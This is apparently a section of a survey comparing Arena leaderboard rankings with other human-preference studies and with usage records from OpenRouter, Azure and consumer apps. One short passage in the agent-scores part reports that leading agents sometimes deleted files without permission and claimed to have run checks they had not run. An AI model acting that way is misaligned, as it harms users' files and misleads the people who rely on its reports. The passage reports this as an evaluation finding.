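Several studies ask people to compare two unnamed models, as Arena does, but recruit other voters or collect votes inside a tool people use for work. If their rankings resemble Arena's, Arena's scores are more likely to hold for people who never visit the site. A *rank correlation* measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

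### A panel balanced by age, ethnicity and politics

Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid research, publishes a ranking called HUMAINE. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and balanced the sample across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. All three work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

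Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to both models. The median conversation had six turns, while the average on Arena is 1.31. Participants then picked a winner or called a tie, overall and on four qualities, such as communication style. They were looking for information in 71.5% of conversations and wanted technical help in only 2.4%.

HUMAINE's score extends the Bradley–Terry model. It gives ties their own probability instead of counting them as half a win, and lets a model's strength vary with the voter's group. If η is A's advantage over B for a particular voter, then

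P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

The number ν sets how common ties are. The term η combines the difference in the two models' general strength with adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers estimated all the adjustments together, so they could separate the effect of age from that of party even if young voters were mostly Democrats. They then weighted the groups to match census data.

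Of the 28 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. DeepSeek V3 0324 was second. The next three had scores too close to separate. All five were still on the text board that Arena (2026) published on 18 November, which ranked 422 models:

| Model | HUMAINE rank | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | 2 | 173 |
| Magistral Medium | 3 | 288 |
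| Grok 4 | 4 | 156 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 154 |

Both rankings put Gemini first among these five, but they disagree sharply about Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral. The choice of voters may not be the only reason, because Arena's default score adjusts for length and formatting and HUMAINE's doesn't. Longer conversations may also have helped Magistral, which HUMAINE's participants ranked second for how smoothly it kept a conversation going but seventh for task performance and reasoning.

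### Age divided the voters most

A model's rank within one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among Americans, Magistral came first with people aged 18 to 34 but fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it came second and tenth with the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people, ranking first with them in both countries.

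Caoui inferred from Arena's votes that people disagree about style, but Arena's data can't show who disagrees with whom. HUMAINE suggests that the disagreement is partly between age groups, and Arena's voters may well be younger than the public.

Each age group's ranking differs modestly from the overall ranking. If the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, an average shift of 2.8 places among 28 models corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the two. The differences matter more when choosing between the top models, since a company with young American customers would have picked a different model from one with older customers.

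Chance probably explains some of the movement. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared only about 130 to 190 times per group. Scoring each group separately would have given a standard error of around 25 to 30 Arena points, but the researchers' formula reduces this by drawing on the whole sample. Chance should also affect ethnic and political groups about as much as age groups, so it doesn't easily explain why the shifts for age were about twice as large.

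Small groups make it even harder to tell whether two populations really prefer different models in a particular pair. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial disagreement between groups over such pairs in Arena's data, and also analyses HUMAINE votes by ethnicity and politics. Republicans in the HUMAINE data cast 2,998 votes on 15 models, or about 29 for each of the 105 possible pairs, which is few enough for a majority to flip by chance.

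Older participants in HUMAINE also chose ties more often, at 12.5% for those aged 55 and over against 9.7% for the youngest group. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of all verdicts were ties. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test these qualities, so a user might use a model for months before discovering a serious difference.

HUMAINE's sample represents the public better than a group of self-selected visitors does, but it still consists of people who sign up for paid online studies. The weighting doesn't correct for education or comfort with technology.

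### Voting in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI labels data for AI companies and sells evaluation services, so it competes with Arena for customers. It launched its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale that year, according to OODAloop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*. The leaderboard didn't obviously favour Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick came 12th of 13.

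The voters are Scale's contributors, who can chat with many companies' models in its app and switch between them. They aren't paid for voting and get free access to the models, a Scale product manager told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Occasionally, the app offers users a choice between their current model's next answer and a challenger's, with both models' names hidden. Users can decline before seeing the answers. After a vote, the app reveals the names and encourages the user to switch to the winner.

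This makes the setting more natural than Arena's, but the voters are not typical of the public. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), their median age was 31, and 88.6% had attended college or were still attending. About a third were in Asia and a quarter in North America. Coding made up 12.4% of their prompts, almost the same share as on Arena.

The table compares Showdown's scores from 20 September 2025 with the same models' order on Arena's November 2026 board. Showdown used preview versions of the two Gemini models.

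| Model | Showdown score | Place on Showdown | Place among these 13 on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1113 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1094 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1075 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1069 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 1067 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1066 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1060 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 1039 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 1033 | 9 | 10 |
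| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1028 | 10 | 9 |
| o3 | 1025 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1000 | 12 | 13 |
| o4-mini | 993 | 13 | 11 |

The rank correlation is about 0.45. This is weak evidence that the rankings agree, because two unrelated rankings of 13 models would have a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in eight.

Part of the disagreement comes from Showdown's statistical adjustments rather than from its voters. Its default score adjusts for loading time as well as style. Without these adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first, as on HUMAINE, and the correlation between Showdown's order and Arena's was about 0.63.

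The adjustment for loading time matters most for models that reason at length before answering. On Arena, the thinking version of each Claude model in the table ranks above the ordinary one, while on Showdown it ranks below. Before the adjustment, the two versions of Opus 4.1 were tied on Showdown, as were those of Opus 4. Showdown's voters tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, so correcting for loading time lowers slow models' scores. That preference seems to conflict with Caoui's suggestion that delays make reasoning models less popular. Scale AI suspects that people see a longer wait as a sign of careful thought, though slow answers may also be better in ways its formula doesn't account for.

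In November 2025, Scale AI reported that Showdown's users ranked GPT-5 significantly lower than other models. GPT-5 Chat, a separate version, had led Showdown's leaderboard in September. Arena ranks GPT-5 with high reasoning effort 12 places above GPT-5 Chat.

Scale had promised rankings by region, profession and age. *SEAL Showdown*, a summary on the personal site joshuaberkowitz.us, says people aged 30 to 50 preferred ChatGPT, while younger and older users favoured Claude and Gemini. It doesn't give the size of the differences, so it is much weaker evidence than HUMAINE's.

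The model that Scale's users used most came only fourth in their own blind votes. Scale mentions in passing that they talked to GPT-4.1 far more than to any other model, even though they could switch freely. One reason may be that GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, four months before the two top-ranked models. It may also have been the app's default.

### Programmers choosing code in their editor

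*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers while they worked. Its team, which included two of Chatbot Arena's founders, built a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. As the user typed, the extension showed two suggested continuations, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserted the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower one, and the researchers counted each insertion as a vote. Users could also ignore both and keep typing.

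Such a vote means more than a click on Arena, because the chosen code goes into the programmer's own file. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. Those votes cover only a tiny share of the over 4.5 million suggestions the extension served in that time. The researchers didn't track whether users kept the code they inserted.

DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ranking, with Mistral's Codestral close behind. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Arena's coding category, 0.48 with its general board, and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three standard coding benchmarks. Chat votes therefore seem to predict programmers' choices better than benchmark scores do. However, each comparison covers at most ten models, so the correlations are imprecise and the difference between 0.62 and 0.48 could easily be chance.

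Programmers using Copilot Arena in an editor ask for different things than people using Chatbot Arena in a chat window. Most Copilot Arena requests involved filling a gap in existing code, compared with 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts contained any code. The longest 5% of requests exceeded about 18,000 characters in Copilot Arena, compared with 7,800 in Chatbot Arena's coding category.

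Chi and colleagues tested which features of a task mattered by splitting the votes and looking for pairs of models whose win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points:

| Comparison | Pairs with a large change, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Website and server code vs algorithm design | 14 |
| Long vs short context | 8 |
| Filling a gap vs continuing the code | 7 |
| Other programming languages vs Python | 3 |

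The type of task had the largest effect. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did substantially better against four rivals on website and server code than on algorithms, while Llama 3.1 405B did worse against four. Some of the smaller effects may be noise. The comparison by request length used only the longest and shortest fifths of the requests. If the votes were evenly spread, each pair of models had roughly 50 votes in each group, and chance alone would produce about four of the eight large changes.

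The ranking also depends on how the researchers connected the models to the editor. Chat models were poor at filling gaps in code until the researchers had them repeat some of the surrounding code and then removed the repetition. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a gap-filling test from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. The same models might therefore rank differently in a coding tool that a company builds itself.

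The extension showed the two suggestions only when both were ready, so speed had little influence on which one won. Users accepted fewer suggestions when the wait was longer, so speed did affect whether they voted. A slow model could therefore rank well in this test and still lose users in a real product.

### Arena's scores for agents

In June 2026, Arena began ranking models as agents, which carry out jobs in several steps using tools such as web search and a command line. This ranking replaces pairwise votes with signals from each session. Arena picks the session's main model at random and originally measured five things:

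- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on the approve or disapprove buttons for a task was an approval.
- **Praise or complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaints.
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixed a mistake to the user's satisfaction after a correction.
- **Bash recovery:** how many attempts the agent needed to recover from a failed command.
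- **Tool hallucination:** whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a model does than a mix in which every model handles an equal share of sessions:

effect of model m = average result with m − average result with the mix

The published score, called net improvement, is the average of the five effects. For example, if users approved 60% of tasks with one model and 50% with the mix, that model's effect on confirmed success would be +10 points. Recent sessions count more than old ones.

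In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the agent board but seventh on the text board. IT之家 reported a net improvement of 27.44% for Fable 5.2 on the agent board. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 19.12% and Gemini 4 Neon with 18.29%.

The difference could come from the measure or from the work, because people give agents different tasks than they give chatbots. Arena's web-development board helps separate these explanations because it ranks models on coding tasks by blind votes. The table compares both vote-based boards with Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on coding work using session signals. A dash means the model was outside the top ten.

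| Model | Text, by votes | Web development, by votes | Coding Index, by signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 5 | 6 |

The same three Claude models lead both coding rankings in the same order, although one ranking uses votes and the other uses signals. The gap between the text and agent boards therefore seems to come more from the kind of work than from the switch from votes to signals. The comparison is imperfect because the users differ and some models ran at different effort settings. Still, a company choosing a coding model would have learned more from Arena's web-development votes than from its main ranking.

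Random assignment keeps differences between the users each model attracts from biasing the agent scores, as it does for Arena's votes. It works less well for signals that depend on how users react. If people who get poor work from one model leave without giving feedback, while users of another stay and complain, the first model will look better in a comparison of the sessions with feedback.

The combined score also depends on which signals Arena includes and how it defines them. Fable 5.2 leads the Coding Index by 107 points, but on task completion alone it is second, eight points behind Sonnet 5.5. Its lead must come from praise, steerability and reliable use of the command line. Until Arena changed the definition on 30 September 2026, steerability measured only how well a model fixed its mistakes, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. In October, Arena also replaced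 bash recovery with a measure of how often commands fail, which moved many models up or down.

Some failures may not affect users' reactions. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index after finding that leading agents sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. A user who believes a false claim about checks may well approve the task.

Arena publishes the cost of each task separately from the score. On the Coding Index, the median task cost $33.11 and took an hour with Fable 5.2, compared with $2.17 and 17 minutes with Gemini 4 Carbon. Cheaper models can also come fairly close in quality. On an Arena chart from autumn 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol achieved about two thirds of Claude Opus 5.5's net improvement for an eighth of the cost ($0.75 a task against $6.17).

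## Usage records from developers and businesses

Developers and companies that build products on language models pay by the token, whereas voting on Arena is free. Two services record many of their choices of model: OpenRouter, the marketplace whose ranking came up in the Llama 4 case, and Azure, the Microsoft cloud service through which businesses rent models.

### What the records count

OpenRouter charges developers 5.5% on the credit they buy. Changing models takes little work there, so quality should affect choices more than it does where customers have a contract with one company. The site ranks models by tokens, counting both prompts and answers. According to a note in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, this total does not measure users, requests or spending, and it excludes requests that customers keep private.

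Long prompts have a large effect on a model's token total. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. By late 2025 the average request had grown from around 1,500 prompt tokens to over 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 tokens to 400. Requests about code often contain more than 20,000 prompt tokens, so one such request adds as much to a model's total as three average requests.

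Some models also use more tokens for the same work. On one set of benchmarks, Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens, compared with a median of 63 million for other models (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

Token counts are an even worse guide to spending, because prices differ so much. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, multiplied OpenRouter's token counts by list prices. At those prices, Anthropic's models brought in about $2.7 million in the week of 14 September 2025, Google's $831,000 and DeepSeek's $76,000. From May to September, open-weight models processed 21% of the tokens but brought in only 4% of the revenue. List prices probably overstate what heavy users pay, since many providers discount prompts that customers send repeatedly. Two of the ten most used models in early September 2026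 were free versions.

OpenRouter covers a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate its share at roughly 0.3% to 1% of the business of selling model output to developers, and it excludes use of apps such as ChatGPT. Most of its customers are app developers, often at young companies. Programming grew from 11% of its tokens in early 2025 to over half by the end of the year, while coding made up 13% of Arena's prompts. A few tools account for much of the traffic. In one week of April 2025, two coding assistants, Cline and Roo Code, processed about 546 billion tokens, or roughly 30% of OpenRouter's total.

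The Azure records show how many tokens each company used each day on each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Unlike OpenRouter's public figures, they can show whether a business uses several models. However, almost all the widely used models on Azure in that period came from OpenAI, and a company that used OpenAI's models on Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only OpenAI's.

### What buyers did with cheap alternatives

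In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined both sets of records with an index of eight benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The index doesn't include Arena votes, so "quality" in their results means benchmark performance. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

The researchers first compared the prices of 152 models, adjusting for index score, age, maker and the length of text a model can handle. With all these adjustments, an open-weight model cost about 87% less than a closed one with the same score (the logarithm of the price was 2.00 lower, and e^−2.00 is about 0.135). The researchers round this to 90% in their summary. Only a closed model's maker and licensed partners can run it, whereas some popular open-weight models had more than 20 competing providers.

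Three studies of OpenRouter data estimate that closed models processed most of the tokens in 2025, though open-weight models should have dominated if only benchmarks and price mattered. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open share stayed below 30%, but their detailed results show it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December as developers took up Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model from xAI. Nagle and Yue's average for May to September is 21%, and Aubakirova and colleagues put the share at about a third in late 2025. The estimates probably differ because the teams treated free use differently and included different models.

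Most of this use went to models well below the best available at the time. In December 2025 the top model scored over 0.7 on the benchmark index, but half of all tokens went to models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. A developer who needs product descriptions translated may gain nothing from a model that is better at physics. For tasks like this, a ranking helps rule out models that aren't good enough, but the order at the top hardly matters.

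According to Tunguz's *model release exhaustion*, this pattern continued into 2026, though an investor's blog post deserves less weight. In one week of August, the models that accounted for about 80% of the tokens he could attribute cost an average of around $0.50 per million tokens, which was one-fortieth of Claude Fable 5's price by his measure.

Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of that month's tokens, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Comparing Arena scores with use can therefore give a different result a few months later, even if voters' opinions of each model haven't changed.

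The Azure records help show whether customers pick the best model for each job or settle on one, which Arena votes can't show. In mid-2023 about a quarter of companies used more than one model in a given month, and by mid-2025 about half did. But most companies with several models sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most companies were trying out alternatives rather than dividing up their work. Of Caoui's two extreme assumptions, this is closer to the one in which each user commits to a single AI company, although Azure's limited range of models weakens the evidence.

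Fradkin (2025) had earlier found in *Demand for LLMs* that popular apps on OpenRouter used a wide mix of models. The two findings are compatible, because each Cline user may have stuck to one model even though the app's traffic was a mix of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

In a 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis use only OpenRouter data. They again report the 90% discount, the rapid turnover and the differences between tasks. Their summary of the main results doesn't include the finding that companies settle on one model, so the 2025 draft is still the source for it.

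### Arena scores and use across 98 models

Nagle and Yue provide the most direct published test of whether Arena scores go with use. They matched OpenRouter's token counts for July 2025 with prices, benchmark results and Arena scores. The regression that uses Arena scores covers 98 models and gives:

log(tokens) = 21.93 − 0.81 × log(price) − 1.36 × open + 1.46 × T + 0.11 × E

T is the model's score on Arena's text board and E is its score on English prompts alone, both in standard deviations. The variable "open" is 0.5 for open-weight models and −0.5 for closed ones.

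Neither Arena score has a clear effect on its own, since both standard errors are about 1.7, larger than the effects themselves. But a model's overall score and its English score are almost the same number, so the regression can't separate the two, and the sum of their effects is more informative. The regression predicts that a model one standard deviation higher on both scores would process e^1.57, or about 4.8, times as many tokens as another model with the same price and type of licence.

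Nagle and Yue don't give a margin of error for this sum. Their standard errors imply that the two scores have a correlation of about 0.99, which would give the sum a standard error of roughly 0.3. The combined effect is therefore very probably real. This is the best evidence that Arena scores are related to use, at least across a wide range of models.

At the same scores, a model that cost 10% more processed about 7% fewer tokens, and an open-weight model processed about 74% fewer than a closed one. All these variables together explain only 43% of the variation in use. The result doesn't show that a higher score causes more use, because a company with a large budget may both train a model that voters like and have the sales staff to promote it.

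The same data contain evidence against a close link. In summer 2025, 76.5% of the tokens that went to closed models went to ones with a higher price and a lower Arena score than at least one open-weight model. When Nagle and Yue simulated moving this work to the best-value alternative, the average Arena score rose from 1372 to 1418 and the average price fell from $1.79 to $0.53 per million tokens. A 46-point lead implies winning about 57% of blind votes, so these customers were paying more than three times as much for answers that Arena's voters liked slightly less.

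Benchmarks gave similar results. Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for preferring a model, including the work of switching, trust in a known supplier, legal liability, worries about Chinese models and qualities that no score measures. Some of these reasons are good, but others are mistaken. For example, Nagle and Yue have met organisations that believed an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors.

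They describe open-weight models as reaching about 97% of closed models' performance on Arena, which makes the gap in quality look smaller than it is. Only the differences between Arena scores matter, and the 3% gap is roughly 40 points, which corresponds to a 56% win rate for the closed model.

### The reversal of 2026

By July 2026, closed models no longer had most of OpenRouter's traffic. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, estimated how much of it went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

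| Week beginning | All tokens, in trillions | Closed models from the four labs, in trillions | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' token volume grew nearly fortyfold in eighteen months and almost tripled in the last six. Their share fell because other models grew much faster, which may reflect new work going to cheap models more than existing customers leaving.

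Arena's text board didn't change in the same way. In the first week of September 2026, eight of its top ten models came from Anthropic or Google and the other two from Meta. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter that week came from those three companies. Eight were Chinese, led by Tencent's Hy4 preview with 14.7 trillion tokens. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in second place with 12.9 trillion, and a free model from Nvidia.

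Shares of spending may differ greatly from shares of tokens. In summer 2025, closed models cost about eight times as much per token as open-weight ones. If that ratio still held and all the other traffic went to open-weight models, 23% of the tokens would account for about 70% of the spending. Surveys of company spending provide more direct evidence.

The reversal also makes it less likely that closed models led in 2025 because customers were deeply loyal or found switching difficult. Taboga concludes that such obstacles slow switching but don't prevent it, citing Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

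### A worked example from September 2026

In a small calculation, the apparent link between scores and use depends on price and on which models are compared. The table pairs Arena text scores with OpenRouter tokens for the week to 6 September 2026. The scores come from IT之家, except the GLM 5.3 Flash score, which comes from Arena at about the same time. Where Arena tested a model at several effort settings, the table uses the highest score. It leaves out Meta's two models, which OpenRouter may not have offered.

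| Model | Arena text score | Price per million tokens, input / output | OpenRouter tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | $10 / $50 | under 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1505 | $5 / $25 | under 2.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 | $10 / $50 | under 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1502 | $5 / $25 | under 2.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1494 | $0.75 / $3.75 | under 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1493 | $5 / $25 | under 2.35 |
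| Kimi K3 | 1489 | $3 / $15 | under 2.35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1482 | $1.40 / $4.40 | 3.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1480 | $2 / $6 | under 2.35 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1475 | $0.15 / $0.50 | 12.4 |

Eight of these models were outside OpenRouter's top ten, so each processed fewer than the 2.35 trillion tokens of the tenth-place model. If the eight are treated as tied, the rank correlation between Arena score and tokens is −0.62. Depending on their true order, it could range from −0.99, if that order were the exact reverse of Arena's, to 0.12, if it matched Arena's exactly. Across the whole group, then, a higher score did not go with noticeably more use.

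Price explains much of the negative result. The models that voters liked best were also the most expensive, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between score and price. The correlation between price and tokens is −0.63. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are linked once a third has been taken into account:

(−0.62 + 0.81 × 0.63) / √((1 − 0.81²)(1 − 0.63²)) ≈ −0.25

With only ten models, a value of −0.25 could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for price, there is no clear sign that people avoid high-scoring models, and no sign that they seek them out.

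Price can't fully explain the differences in usage. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than GLM 5.3 and cost less, yet it processed fewer tokens. It was new to Arena that week, so developers may have had little time to adopt it.

The choice of models matters even more than price. All ten are close to the top of Arena's board, and the gap between first and last is 32 points, which implies that Claude Fable 5 would beat GLM 5.3 Flash in only 55% of votes. A relationship that is obvious across a whole population can disappear in a group whose members are nearly alike, which statisticians call *restriction of range*. For instance, height has a large effect on who becomes a professional basketball player, but it predicts little about which professionals score most.

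Adding weaker models could make the correlation positive. Arena's list of good models at each price includes six with scores from 1274 to 1382, among them Google's Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. All six cost less than GLM 5.3 Flash, and none was in OpenRouter's top ten. If each of them processed fewer tokens than any model in the table, the rank correlation across all 16 would be 0.66, instead of −0.62 for the original ten. That assumption is a guess, but the result agrees with the positive link that Nagle and Yue found across 98 models.

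A related problem is that comparing only popular models makes scores look less important than they are. A weak model usually becomes popular only if it is free, very cheap or unusually suited to one job. A list of popular models includes these exceptions but leaves out the many weak models that hardly anyone uses.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026) compares quality with token use for 26 models that had been among OpenRouter's 50 most used on at least one day in the month to 1 November 2026. The rank correlation was −0.13 (p = 0.53), so there was no detectable link, and adjusting for price didn't change that. The result deserves little weight here because The Stochastic Parrot runs its analyses by machine, and this one measured quality with the Artificial Analysis index because Arena's scores weren't available in a convenient form.

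Arena's text score may also be the wrong score to compare with OpenRouter's traffic, about half of which is programming. On Arena's coding board in the same week, GLM 5.3 Flash was ninth with 1534 points, 18 behind the leader, Claude Opus 4.7. With that gap, Opus would be expected to win 52.6% of matchups between the two, but it cost $5 per million input tokens, compared with $0.15 for GLM. Judged by coding score and price together, GLM's heavy use fits its ranking well.

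### Use after a new release

Measuring how taking first place affects a new model's use requires a comparison with other new releases that didn't reach the top. A model usually takes first place when it has just come out, so its use starts from zero and is bound to rise, whatever its score.

Fradkin followed three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that use of a new model jumped at first and settled within a few weeks. Demirer and colleagues have since replaced this work with a longer record and more releases:

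| Release | Type of model | What happened on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | Fast and cheap | Grew quickly with no obvious loss for rivals |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Frontier | Replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost token for token |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Frontier | Grew steadily while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 levelled off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 | Fast and cheap | Grew with little visible loss for rivals |
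| Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | Frontier | Took its use mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Fast and cheap, for coding | Coincided with an unusual jump in OpenRouter's total tokens |

These case studies compare use before and after a release, so anything else that happened at the same time could affect the result. For example, a large app might have joined OpenRouter that week. xAI made Grok Code Fast 1 free for a while, which makes the jump in its use hard to interpret.

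Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most relevant case because it led Arena when Llama 4 came out in April 2025. Fradkin found that its use rose quickly but stayed below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of which was first on Arena. His data are a poor test of demand because they end on 11 April, when many developers had only had access to a free version with strict limits. Google's share of OpenRouter's tokens, counting Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 together, later rose to just over 40% in mid-2025. The top score may have had a delayed effect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was never a frontier model, also contributed to that rise.

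The two Claude releases suggest that many customers choose a family of models and then move to its newest model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took almost no usage from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. If developers were following a leaderboard, a better Claude should have drawn users from every lab. Arena's ranking within a family may not match customers' moves to newer models either. In September 2026, Arena's voters still ranked Claude Opus 4.6 above the newer Claude Opus 5.

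Heavy use doesn't require a high text score or always follow from first place. Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text board in early September 2026 but was outside OpenRouter's top ten. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was seventh on an OpenRouter list from later that autumn, with 8.2 trillion tokens. It ranked fifth on Arena's text board on 22 November, and the four models above it (three versions of Gemini 4 and Meta's Muse Wonder) were all outside OpenRouter's top ten.

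OpenRouter also has some evidence on continued use. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they first tried a model and checked how many came back in later months. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. Later groups left much faster. The researchers believe that a model keeps its early users when it is the first to do some job well enough, because those users build their software around it. Early users may also differ from later ones, for instance by having a serious project ready. The researchers work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenRouter.

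Llama 4 Maverick had no such loyal group. Users who started in any month soon left, which again fits the low rank of its released version. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no loyal group either, although it was one of the most used models of early 2025, so heavy use at one point is weak evidence that people will stay. GPT-4o-mini kept many of the users who started with it in July 2024. Arena voters also liked it that summer, although style control lowered its rank. Those users may have stayed as much for its low price as for the answers that voters liked.

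## Subscriptions, company spending and satisfaction surveys

Most people who use language models use them through apps such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which OpenRouter's records don't cover. Companies publish user numbers for these apps but rarely say which model each user gets. A comparison with Arena therefore has to match each company with its highest-ranked model.

### User numbers beside the Arena ranking

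| Period | First on Arena's text board | User numbers from the same months |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meta AI: 1 billion a month |
| August–September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | ChatGPT: 1.2 billion a week; Claude's mobile app: 157 million a month |
| October–December 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | ChatGPT: over 1.2 billion a week, over 100 million of them paying; Gemini: 1 billion a month |

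Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, a comparison on the small independent site The News in Data, collects the 2025 and summer 2026 numbers, including an estimate for Claude by the research firm Similarweb. The Gemini figure comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relays a Bloomberg report on ChatGPT's paying users.

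OpenAI has the largest app, but none of its models led the board on these dates. In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI had no model in the top ten, although ChatGPT had just passed a billion weekly users. By 2 November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion, a gain of 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

OpenAI reports weekly users, while Google and Meta report monthly users. The weekly count is stricter, because someone who opens an app once a month is included in every monthly total but in only some weekly ones. The word "active" can also mislead, because it doesn't specify a period. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) dates from 31 July, but OpenAI places its first week with a billion users in August, so the July figure probably covered more than a week.

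Outside estimates show the same order of popularity. In May 2026 the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

This order reverses Arena's from early September, when Anthropic's best model ranked above Google's and Google's above OpenAI's. With only three companies, a complete reversal would happen by chance one time in six, so it doesn't suggest that a high score puts users off. But the apps' popularity with consumers clearly doesn't follow Arena rank.

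Growth might be a fairer test than a company's total, which reflects years of history. Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million to 157 million monthly users in the year to August 2026, about seventeenfold. Gemini gained 350 million users in a year to pass a billion, a rise of roughly 54% (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The company that led Arena in September therefore had the faster percentage growth, but Claude started from a very small base, and Gemini added more than twice as many people.

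Claude's models were also strong before the app became popular. Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, when the app had 9 million users, and Arena's voters still rank it above Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat from the same period. If high scores attract consumers, the effect can take a long time.

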